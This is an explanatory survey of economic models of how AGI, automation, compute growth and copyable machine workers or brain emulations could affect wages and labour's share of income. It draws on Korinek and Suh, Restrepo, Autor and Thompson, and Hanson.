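Korinek and Suh, whose model produces the threshold formula, measure a task's complexity by the computation a machine needs to do it. Walking over uneven ground is easy for people but takes far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. Korinek and Suh divide jobs into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the tasks in an ordinary job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and reading their faces. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time.

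The effect on wages depends heavily on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. The brain's finite computing power suggests they do, in which case machines eventually reach that maximum. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh simulate both cases and a mixture of the two.

| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
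| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The two AGI scenarios span the range of 5 to 20 years that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in May 2023. In both, wages must eventually fall however much people save, because an economy that automates everything has to pass the threshold K/(K+L), which is always less than one. In the bout of automation, the economy passes the threshold at first, but investment keeps raising the threshold while automation slows, and after some years labour is scarce again.

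To match an economy where labour earns 66% of income, Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines doing 61% of tasks. That is already slightly more automation than would maximise the wage if the capital stock were fixed. If investment only replaced worn-out machines, further automation would lower pay from the start, and even the business-as-usual scenario depends on capital continuing to grow. The wage "collapse" in their model is a fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, or nearly two-thirds, with everyone still employed.

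Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the paper's parameters, capital in a nearly automated economy grows by 18% a year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run. Faster automation raises wage growth until the automation rate reaches 9%, when wages grow by 18% a year. At an automation rate of 12%, wages grow by only 12% a year, and above 18% they collapse. These limits are very high because capital is assumed to grow very fast. In an economy that could add only 4% a year to its capital, wages would collapse if machines took over more than 4% of the remaining tasks each year.

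A government could try to keep automation at the pace that is best for wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would not have to intervene until year 14. After that, wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

Other extensions change the outlook for wages considerably. If minerals or some other input in fixed supply receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even under business as usual. If machines also automate research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

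Another version of the model assumes that capital cannot change its use. A tractor, for example, cannot be turned into a chip. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, people still do most of them at first because there isn't enough compute. Wages fall as firms build more compute and machines take over those tasks. Wages start to rise again once machines do the whole group, because further investment then adds capital without displacing more workers.

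### Which part of a job machines take

The main version of this model treats all workers as identical. Korinek and Suh also consider the case where people differ in the most complex task they can do. Automation then replaces workers one group at a time. Those whose tasks have all been automated earn only what a unit of capital earns, while pay keeps rising for the shrinking group who can do more complex tasks.

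Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, look instead at the tasks within a job. They assume that a worker must do all the tasks that machines don't, so only people who can do the hardest of those tasks qualify. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise, fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

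They compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving that required training. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Over the same period, their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

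Two occupations could differ for many reasons, so Autor and Thompson test the idea on 303 occupations. They compare lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018, and rate a task as more expert if its description uses rarer, more specialised words. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain in relative pay and lose jobs, while those that lost expert tasks did the opposite. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping.

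This theory predicts that if AI took over diagnosis and left doctors to examine and reassure patients, there would be more doctors, earning less. An occupation can therefore grow while automation makes its skills less valuable. The protection accounting clerks had also depended on computers being unable to do the expert half of the job.

### New tasks, and whether machines could do those too

The worked example has a fixed set of tasks, but technology also creates new tasks. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models two kinds of innovation: one lets capital take over existing tasks, and the other creates new versions of tasks, in which people have a comparative advantage. Automation lowers the labour share and can lower wages, while new tasks have the opposite effects. If the two keep pace, the share of tasks that machines do can stay constant indefinitely.

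In the worked example, new tasks that brought b back from 0.7 to 0.6 would raise the wage from 1.99 to 2.56 and the labour share from 42% to 64%. But output would fall from 4.71 to 4.00 unless the new tasks were more productive than those they replaced. Employers therefore need a reason to adopt new tasks other than creating work for people. Some researchers do not model new tasks separately. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, counts automation net of any tasks that technology adds.

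MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a study of census records by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of American workers had jobs that did not exist before 1970. New work paid more than older jobs did for similar workers, and the premium was four times as large when the work came from new technology as when it came from changes in taste, income or population. Young and highly educated people were the most likely to have new jobs. For people without a degree, recent new work was more often in health and personal services, which tend to pay less than the factory and office jobs that were new in 1950.

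New tasks have not always kept up with automation. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo use industry data to explain why US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They find that automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks brought fewer of them back into work and productivity grew more slowly. The Stone Center estimates that the US labour share has fallen by 10% since the early 2000s, with much of the fall coming before AI could write or program.

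Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks could protect wages once machines match every human ability. They argue that new jobs only recombine the same basic tasks. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before language models existed. A machine that could do each of them, and combine them as well as a person does, could do prompt engineering as soon as the job existed.

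Their model assumes that human work breaks down into a fixed list of abilities. We cannot test this assumption against the history of new occupations, because no earlier machine had the full range of human abilities. But the census study gives some reason to take the argument seriously. The extra pay in new work fades as more people acquire the skills, which suggests that the extra pay depends on how long people take to learn those skills. Once one machine has learned a new job, its owner can copy the software to every other machine that can run it.

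## What is human labour worth once machines can do every task?

Once machines can learn every kind of work, including jobs that do not exist yet, employers will pay a person no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. Restrepo derives this limit from a general model of production and works out what happens to total wages and labour's share of income. Trammell and Korinek also consider the case where people and machines are imperfect substitutes, and find that wages could rise, stagnate or fall.

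### Restrepo's two premises

In Restrepo's model, people and machines can both contribute to any task. The quantity of a task is

X = L + Q / q

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and q is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Output depends on the quantities of all the tasks and has constant returns to scale. The main model has no other inputs, such as land. For physical work, Q stands for a bundle of compute and energy that also runs the machinery.

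One premise is that q eventually becomes finite for every task and settles at some positive number. The other is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Restrepo treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into any kind of work, so a society can have the recipe and still leave most work to people because it has too little compute.

Take an economy of clinics with 100 people, where every treatment needs nursing and record-keeping. Its daily output, in dollars of constant value, is

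Y = 200 × (N × R)^0.5

where N is the number of days' worth of nursing and R the number of days' worth of record-keeping. Machines need 4 units of compute to do a day's nursing and 1 unit to do a day's records. With no compute at all, half the people nurse and half keep records, output is $10,000 and everyone earns $100 a day.

### Why machines take over every bottleneck

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the task does too, or when an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, doing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit both stay bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. Nursing and record-keeping are both bottlenecks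 in the clinic economy, because if the number of nurses stayed fixed while records multiplied, an extra nurse would become more and more valuable.

The first step in proving that machines end up doing some of every bottleneck task is to show that output grows without limit as compute grows. Society could always divide its compute equally among the tasks. Under constant returns, doubling the compute would then double what the machines produce, and the best plan produces at least as much as this equal split.

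If only people did a bottleneck task, its output could not keep growing, so the value of one more unit would rise without limit, which is what defines a bottleneck. The cost of using a machine would not rise with it, because each additional unit of compute is worth no more than the last. Eventually a firm would gain by moving compute into the task, though people may keep doing it alongside the machines.

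### From a product to a sum

Once machines do some of the nursing, a person who nurses for a day frees 4 units of compute for other uses. The 100 people are therefore equivalent to 400 units of compute, and the economy has Q + 400 units in total. The best plan spends half on each task, and output becomes

Y = 50 × (Q + 400)

One more unit of compute adds $50 a day, however many people there are. Everyone works in nursing, because an hour of nursing saves four times as much compute as an hour of record-keeping. One more person therefore adds 4 × $50, or $200 a day, regardless of the amount of compute, and the wage is $200 a day.

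The same reasoning applies to any production function with constant returns, even one where people and compute originally multiplied each other's output. Once compute can be used for every task, labour is another source of compute. Doubling the combined total doubles output, so each unit is worth the same amount, which Restrepo calls A. A worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replace them at the most compute-intensive task they can do.

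| Units of compute | Output per day | Wage per day | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $100 | 100% |
| 100 | $20,000 | $100 | 50% |
| 400 | $40,000 | $200 | 50% |
| 10,000 | $520,000 | $200 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | $50,020,000 | $200 | 0.04% |

Between 100 and 400 units of compute, machines do all the record-keeping and people do all the nursing, so the wage rises as nurses become scarce relative to compute. At 400 units machines start to nurse too, and the wage stops rising. If half the people stopped working when the economy had a million units, output would fall by 0.02%, which is the point of Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*.

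In this model, better algorithms lower the wage when they improve machines faster at the work people do than at other work. If an advance halves the compute needed for both tasks, each unit of compute becomes worth twice as much and the wage stays at $200. If it halves only the compute needed for nursing, the wage falls to about $141. If it cuts the compute needed for records to a quarter and leaves nursing unchanged, the wage doubles to $400.

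The ceiling on wages also applies to supplementary work. Suppose a musician can do no other work, and matching their performance would take 4 units of compute, worth $200. If audiences value the performance at $120, nobody will spend $200 to replace the musician, who keeps the job and earns $120. If musicians became scarce enough to earn more than $200, machines would start to perform. Restrepo argues that such work stays with people because there are enough of them to keep its pay low.

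### Eight billion brains against the stock of chips

To get a sense of scale, Restrepo values each person at the computing power of a human brain, which he puts at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. Eight billion people would then equal 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27 operations per second.

He puts the economy's present computing capacity at 10^21, but more recent figures are higher. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, estimates that the world's AI chips have the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. One H100 can in theory perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The total is about 3 × 10^22 operations per second, which equals the capacity of 30 million human brains on the low estimate of one brain's capacity and 30,000 on the high estimate.

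Labour's share of income cannot exceed its share of this combined computing power, once algorithms exist for every task.

| Compute stock (operations per second) | Highest labour share if a brain does 10^15 | Highest labour share if a brain does 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^22 (start of 2026) | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 10^25 | 44% | 99.9% |
| 10^28 | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10^31 | under 0.001% | 0.08% |
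| 10^54 (a distant upper estimate) | effectively zero | effectively zero |

Today's chips could replace only a small part of human work, even with perfect software. But Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate from the start of 2026, it would match all human brains in about 6 years on the low estimate and 14 on the high one. Restrepo's conclusion hardly depends on the figure of 10^54, which he takes from work on the far future, because labour's share would be negligible long before computing power reached that level.

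These dates depend on the assumption that a machine needs about as much computing power as a human brain to do a person's job. The real requirement could be much higher or lower, and it is changing. Trammell and Korinek cite a review which found that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year.

### A zone without AGI

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. Suppose that after machines have learned to nurse, 10 of the 100 people in the clinic economy move to a zone without AGI and work as they did before. They would produce $1,000 a day there, but the main economy would lose the $200 a day that each of them was adding, or $2,000 in total. In a competitive economy no such move can raise total output, because if it could, somebody would already have profited from making it. People's wages must therefore be at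 least as high as what they could produce in the zone.

The argument concerns total wages, so people with particular skills can still lose. It also depends on people and compute being the only scarce inputs. If nursing required scarce land as well, people in the zone would have to compete for it with the machines outside, and might no longer be able to produce what they once did. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and returns to land combined would still rise. People who own no land could nevertheless be worse off.

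In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are more doubtful. They note that rare earth minerals could hold back growth whatever AI can do, so AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also question constant returns on the demand side. Restrepo's production function covers what people want as well as what firms can make, and there is ample evidence that people change what they buy as they get richer.

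### Smooth and jagged transitions

The path to this economy depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, machines take over tasks only when there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, beginning with the tasks that need the least. A group's wage may drift down while its members move out of a newly automated task, but no wage falls suddenly, and total wages rise throughout. The clinic economy followed this path, with machines taking over the records first and joining in the nursing at 400 units of compute.

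Wages can change suddenly if a lack of algorithms is what holds automation back. Suppose machines can keep records from the start, but nobody knows how to automate nursing until the economy has 10,000 units of compute. By then there is so much record-keeping for each nurse that nurses earn $1,000 a day. When the nursing algorithm arrives, output rises from $200,000 to $520,000 and the wage drops to $200. The nurses had been earning a premium because their skill could not yet be automated. Restrepo shows that a group's wage must fall in this way when its last task is automated, if firms adopt each new algorithm as soon as it arrives.

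The nurses still earn twice what they earned before there was any compute, as the argument about the zone requires. But the comparison that matters to them is with their pay the day before full automation. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. A zone would not restore the nurses' old pay either. Each nurse had worked with 100 units of compute, which now cost $5,000 a day, and a nurse using them produces only $2,000.

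Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two transitions, with some tasks automated once there is enough compute and others once AI improves. *Organizing Intelligence* identifies competition between firms as another source of sudden change. In one example, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually reduces its human specialists to none as the AI improves at their tasks. In another, AI systems become better at coordinating with each other until firms run entirely by AI undercut firms run by people, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at once.

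The paper also shows that the premium for scarce skills can shrink while everyone stays employed. In its model economy of fourteen people, firms can rent copies of an AI of roughly average human ability. The copies expand output and push down its price. Specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, in units of the cost of running one copy. If AI systems coordinate so well that larger firms are always more productive, the cost of AI output falls towards zero in a large enough market. Restrepo assumes constant returns, which rules that case out.

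### Imperfect substitutes

When machines are perfect substitutes for people, Trammell and Korinek write output as

Y = A × K + B × L

where A is now the productivity of machines, K their number, B the productivity of workers and L the number of workers. The wage is B. More machines don't change it, and it rises only with technology that makes workers themselves more productive. Such technology has advanced by about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. But once machines can produce output without people, inventors have more reason to improve the machines, so even this growth may stop.

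The result changes if machines are very good but imperfect substitutes for labour. With a constant elasticity of substitution ε and fixed B and L, the wage is proportional to Y^(1/ε). Suppose labour starts with 60% of income and machines multiply output by 1,000.

| Elasticity of substitution | Wage is multiplied by | Labour share falls from 60% to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.12% |
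| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 0.06% |

Nobody has measured the elasticity for people and AGI, and the table shows how much depends on it.

The table also shows why wages need not fall when the labour share does. The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker. If the share halves while output per worker triples, the wage rises by half. Many forecasts that labour's share will go to zero are therefore compatible with wages many times higher than today's, though workers would be poor compared with the owners of machines.

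Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investment has caught up. If their skills differ, the total wages of the existing population rise, although people whose skills are closest to the immigrants' may earn less. This conclusion assumes that capital and labour are the only inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* treats AI and other equipment as separate inputs. In its model, more AI stops raising the wage once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour reaches 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to the other equipment (so the limit is 3 if α is a third).

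People may keep spending money on a good after a better substitute appears. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, even though motor vehicles and motorboats have replaced them for most purposes. This offers some reassurance for human workers, but the spending on horses is now spread over far fewer of them.

### Work that machines could never do, or never do cheaply

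Wages have a ceiling in Restrepo's model because enough compute can replace anyone, but they have no ceiling in Trammell and Korinek's model of imperfect substitutes, where no number of machines can replace people completely. The models differ in whether they assume that some part of human work will remain that machines can't do, however much is spent on them.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, looks for such work in physical tasks, which take machines far more computation than reasoning does (the paradox of the title). Bara models the case where some essential physical task requires infinite compute. In the clinic economy, this would mean machines never learned to nurse. The wage would then grow with the square root of compute forever, and labour would keep half of all income.

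Bara concludes that labour's share would settle at a positive constant, but that result comes from the Cobb-Douglas function he uses. If the elasticity between physical and mental work were 2, labour's share would go to zero even though the wage rose without limit. If the elasticity were below 1, labour's share would approach 100%, but the shortage of physical work would eventually stop growth.

If physical work can be automated but takes far more compute than mental work, machines will take longer to replace people at it. In Bara's numerical example, a physical task takes ten million times as much compute as a mental one, and compute grows by 22% a year. Machines take over the mental task after about 12 years and the physical one after 92. If compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, the 92 years would shrink to about 20. Until machines took over physical work, people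 with manual skills would earn higher wages under Restrepo's formula, since replacing them would use the most compute.

Compute might also stop growing before it can do every task, which Thompson and colleagues regard as a real possibility. People would then keep the most compute-intensive bottleneck tasks indefinitely. Thompson and colleagues report that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and that most of the recent hardware-driven growth in AI performance has come from buying more hardware. They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of computer vision halved every year.

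One of their examples is out of date. They used the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 to show that some abilities improve little with more compute, because the best AI score was 16% in August 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The slowdown in chips is better evidence that compute could become a lasting limit, though chip sales show no sign of it yet.

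Thompson and colleagues also point out that if AI can do enough tasks for output to grow without limit, an economy can have most of the features of Restrepo's model economy even if people still do some work, such as professional sport.

### When better robots draw equipment away from workers

In the bread economy, owners converted ovens into robots until an oven used by people earned as much as a robot. Trammell and Korinek give a general condition for wages to rise in such an economy. Let A be the output of a robot, B the productivity of workers and α the share of income that equipment earns where people work. Because owners convert more equipment as A rises, the wage is proportional to

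B × A^(−α/(1−α))

and it rises only if B grows faster than α/(1−α) times the growth rate of A. In the bread economy α is a half, so doubling a robot's output from 20 loaves to 40 cuts the wage from 5 loaves to 2.5.

If α is a third, workers' productivity has to grow at least half as fast as that of robots to keep wages from falling. If workers' productivity grew by 2% a year, wages would hold steady if robots improved by 4% a year, but would fall by about 2% a year if robots improved by 8%.

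Extra saving could reverse this decline when machines were unable to do some tasks, but it cannot here, because owners earn more by putting every additional unit of capital into robots than by giving it to workers. The outcome is less severe if robots use the same equipment as people and do the same jobs. Then, with α again at a third, wages fall only if robots improve more than three times as fast as technology in general.

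## What happens to wages and population when workers can be copied?

Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years. The owner of a machine worker can copy its skills in moments and needs only another computer to run them on, so high wages would bring in new competitors within months. Robin Hanson based a growth model on this difference, which he announced in 1998 in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* and finished in 2001 as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Wages in his model keep falling, rather than levelling off as they do in Restrepo's model once machines can do everything, because the computers that replace people get cheaper to build every year and each extra worker adds less to output than the last.

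### When investors build machine workers

In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers that help workers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Hanson makes the exponents add up to less than one, so that returns diminish, because otherwise growth would keep accelerating. Labour is a sum, as in Korinek's equation for AGI:

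L = H + U

where H is people and U is machine workers. Each year society consumes part of its output and invests the rest, either in ordinary capital or in computers that cost P each. The same computer can serve as a tool or as a worker, and P falls steadily relative to the price of other goods.

Anyone who buys a computer gives up interest on the money and also loses value as cheaper computers come out. To be worth buying, the computer must therefore earn

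(I + d) × P

a year, where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. If prices halve every two years, d is about 35% a year. With interest at 10%, a $100,000 computer has to bring in about $45,000 a year.

Investors start to build machine workers when the wage reaches (I + d) × P. Suppose people earn $50,000. While a computer that can replace a person costs $1 million, nobody buys one for that purpose, and wages rise with output per person. Once the price falls to about $112,000, investors break even. From then on, they build more machine workers whenever the wage exceeds (I + d) × P, and the extra workers push the wage back down. Two years later, the computer costs $56,000, and people and machines both earn $25,000.

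A jump in interest rates could delay this fall. If faster growth raised the rate from 10% to 50%, each dollar spent on a computer would have to earn 1.9 times as much, which would offset nearly two years of falling computer prices. But this would happen only once, because the model's interest rate is constant when growth is steady.

### From 4.3% growth to 45%

Hanson chose what he considered conservative numbers. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and let the human population grow by 1.5% a year (n) and general technology by 1% (a). Computer prices halve every two years. Without machine workers, the steady growth rate is

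(a + α × n + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ) = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / 0.48 = 4.3%

With machine workers, it is

(a + (α + γ) × d) / (1 − β − α − γ) = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23 = 45%

The numerator of the growth-rate fraction becomes about five times as large, because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, instead of growing as fast as the human population. The denominator halves, because a richer economy can now invest in more labour as well as more capital. Together, these changes make output double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

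With a constant interest rate, the wage is proportional to P, so it halves every two years, falling by 35% a year. All workers together receive a fixed share of output, so their total pay grows by 45% a year. The number of workers must therefore grow by 80% a year (all rates are compounded continuously). Since people soon make up a tiny part of the workforce, the machine population doubles about every ten months.

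| Years of steady growth with machine workers | Output | Wage | Number of workers | Output per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 2.5 | × 0.5 | × 4.9 | × 2.4 |
| 4 | × 6.1 | × 0.25 | × 24 | × 5.7 |
| 10 | × 90 | × 0.03 | × 2,900 | × 78 |

The last column shows why Hanson thought people could prosper while wages collapsed, as long as they kept a constant fraction of the capital. He also considered a variation in which customers insist on human service for some work, so human wages can keep rising.

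The growth rate is sensitive to the exponents. If all three are a fifth larger, and general technology grows more slowly to compensate, output doubles in less than six months. The fall in wages depends on fewer assumptions. Computers must keep getting cheaper to build, a computer must be able to replace a person completely, and interest rates must stabilize.

### Why wages can rise for a long time first

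In the simplest model, computers go from doing no human jobs to competing for all of them. Hanson's second version ranks jobs by the human advantage, a, which now stands for the number of computers needed to match one person at a job. Computers do the share b of jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. The wage is then

w = ρ × (1 − b) × Y / H

where ρ is the share of output that pays for all jobs, whoever does them.

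Early automation has little effect on the share of jobs left to people. When computers go from doing 1% of jobs to 2%, that share falls by about 1%, but it falls by 10% when they go from 90% to 91%. If output per person grows by 3% a year, wages rise as long as computers take over less than about 3% of the remaining jobs each year.

At the border between human and computer jobs, a person costs a firm the same as the computers that could replace them. If c is the yearly cost of a computer, the wage therefore also equals a(b) × c. Setting the two expressions for the wage equal gives

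a(b) / (1 − b) = ρ × (Y / H) / c

Hanson uses this equation to calculate that machines could go from 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. He supposes that people's advantage is three times as large at the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as at the job a quarter of the way up. As b rises from 0.25 to 0.75, a triples and 1 − b falls to a third of its initial value, so the left side becomes nine times as large. On the right, the cost of a computer falls to a quarter of its initial value over the four years. If output per person grows by 22% a year, about midway between the slow and fast phases, it becomes 2.2 times as large over the same period. Together, these changes make the right side about nine times as large too, since 4 × 2.2 = 8.8.

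The wage falls by only a quarter during those four years, since a triples while c falls to a quarter. This result depends most on the assumption about how much people's advantage varies between jobs. If it varied by a factor of 100 instead of three, the same equations would give a period of about ten years instead of four, and the wage would rise 2.7-fold. In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if the human advantage has a maximum. If it has no maximum and rises quickly enough from job to job, wages can keep growing.

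Hanson later described the same idea as a flood in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Tasks form a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground, and a rising sea covers those that machines do better. The water advances slowly on a steep coast, but if it reaches a wide plateau, a small rise covers a vast number of jobs at once. He expects such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are copies of human brains, because their abilities would be close to human at almost everything.

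### Copying until the profit is gone

Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract law, shared among 1,000 human lawyers who earn $100,000 each. A machine lawyer can now do the same work for $10,000 a year, including electricity and a normal return on the hardware. Whoever runs the first copy makes a profit of almost $90,000. Each further copy lowers every lawyer's pay, but copying remains profitable until there are 10,000 lawyers earning $10,000 each. If the running cost then falls to $5,000, the number of lawyers rises to 20,000 and their pay falls to $5,000.

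Thomas Malthus made this argument about people in 1798. He reasoned that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. His theory has failed for rich countries over the past two centuries because their output grew faster than their population. In Hanson's calibration, output grows by 45% a year, but the machine population grows by 80%.

Wages could fall even if most machines refused to be copied into poverty, because copies of the few that agreed could fill every vacancy. Hanson (1994) made this argument in *If Uploads Come First* about "uploads", computer models of particular people's brains. An uploaded contract lawyer, for example, might agree to be copied if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. Pay for contract lawyers would then fall to the lowest amount that any capable upload accepts, and a large fraction of them would be copies of that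 one upload. Investors would also look for such uploads, since they are the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson expected the values of the few uploads willing to work for the least to dominate soon, because copying would keep favouring them.

The argument depends on competition as well as willingness. A family of copies could limit its own numbers, and Hanson expected some to do so to recover the cost of their training. If the only capable machine lawyer stopped at 1,000 copies, all 2,000 lawyers would earn $50,000 each, and the copies together would make $40 million a year above their running costs. Another supplier with an equally good machine lawyer would then have a strong incentive to undercut them.

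### Owned, indebted or independent

A machine worker could be somebody's property, a free agent in debt for its own creation, or a free agent without debts who rents its hardware. IEEE Spectrum's article adds a fourth possibility, an illegal worker, and argues that human wages would be much the same in every case. Clients care about the price of legal work, and the cost of running a copy does not depend on its legal status.

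A copy's legal status determines who gets the profit while it lasts. When there are 2,000 lawyers and each earns $50,000, a copy brings in $40,000 more than it costs to run. If someone owns the copy, the owner takes all of that profit. An independent copy keeps it and can save to buy its own hardware. An indebted copy might pay $30,000 to its lender and keep $10,000.

If copying continues until pay falls to $10,000, nothing is left in any of the three cases, and the indebted copy cannot make its payments. The lender could then repossess the copy's hardware, so lenders who foresaw the fall in pay would demand quick repayment.

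The long-run difference is in who owns the capital. If machines own nothing, all the returns from them go to people, though perhaps to very few. If machines earn and save for themselves, their share of the capital can grow. Hanson expects the share of income that people control to fall slowly. In an exchange reported in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, says people would hold all the wealth because the machines would be slaves.

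### The Age of Em

Hanson expanded his 1994 essay into *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model that copies the signals of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to copy and can run at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

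In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and supporting services for an em, a software emulation of a scanned human brain. He expects this to happen by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and developers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. In his scenario, humans live on their investments at the margins of em society. Ems often work 12 hours of each subjective day. Many are copies that a worker makes in the morning for a single task, and they end or retire when it is done.

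Cheap copying also removes most of the extra pay for talent. According to a passage from the book quoted by Caplan at Econlib, skilled ems would be as plentiful as any others, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today. Differences in pay would mainly cover training costs. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, but nearly all of those wages would go to ems.

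A factor of four is a wide range. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) asks whether ems who can partly restrain competition would earn 50% more than subsistence or 1% more. If an em costs $10,000 a year to run, it would have $5,000 a year to spend or save in the first case and $100 in the second.

The book also complicates the earlier claim that wages fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson estimates that an em spends about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. If hardware prices halve and energy prices don't change, the total cost of running an em falls by only a quarter. If hardware prices halved every two years for ten years, that cost would fall by 48%, compared with 97% in the 2001 model, and it could never fall by more than half. Wages would therefore stop falling much sooner unless energy became cheaper or computers used less of it.

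### Will anyone be able to copy a brain?

Hanson expects cheap ems within perhaps a century, while Caplan, in Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, gives them a 1% chance of appearing in that time. Both figures are guesses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the current science. According to its *Research Report* (2025), simulations of a small worm reproduce its basic behaviour, and models of the fruit fly's brain predict some of the circuits behind feeding and grooming. Work on mice and people is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

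Even for a fruit fly, a map of the brain's wiring is still some way from a working copy. In September 2026, Google and its partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, described in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind the videos and found that most of the virtual flies did not connect sensation to movement as a real fly does. The creator of the Beat Saber video admitted that the system had learned only one track and made little use of visual input.

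The cost of scanning is another obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping a brain's connections will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, down from $16,000 in 1986. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so one map would cost about $86 billion, and the 1,000 scans in Hanson's wage prediction would cost about $86 trillion. Until scanning became far cheaper, all ems would be copies of a few people, and whoever controlled those scans could restrict copying and keep wages high.

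Others object that AI will do the work long before emulation is possible. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that machines have an advantage over people mainly because computer hardware keeps improving and brains do not, and emulations would run on that same hardware. He thinks brains are also much better integrated than the software people write, so emulations could win back jobs that people had lost to computers. He raised his estimate of the chance that his book will be a useful guide to 80%, from an earlier estimate of at least 5%.

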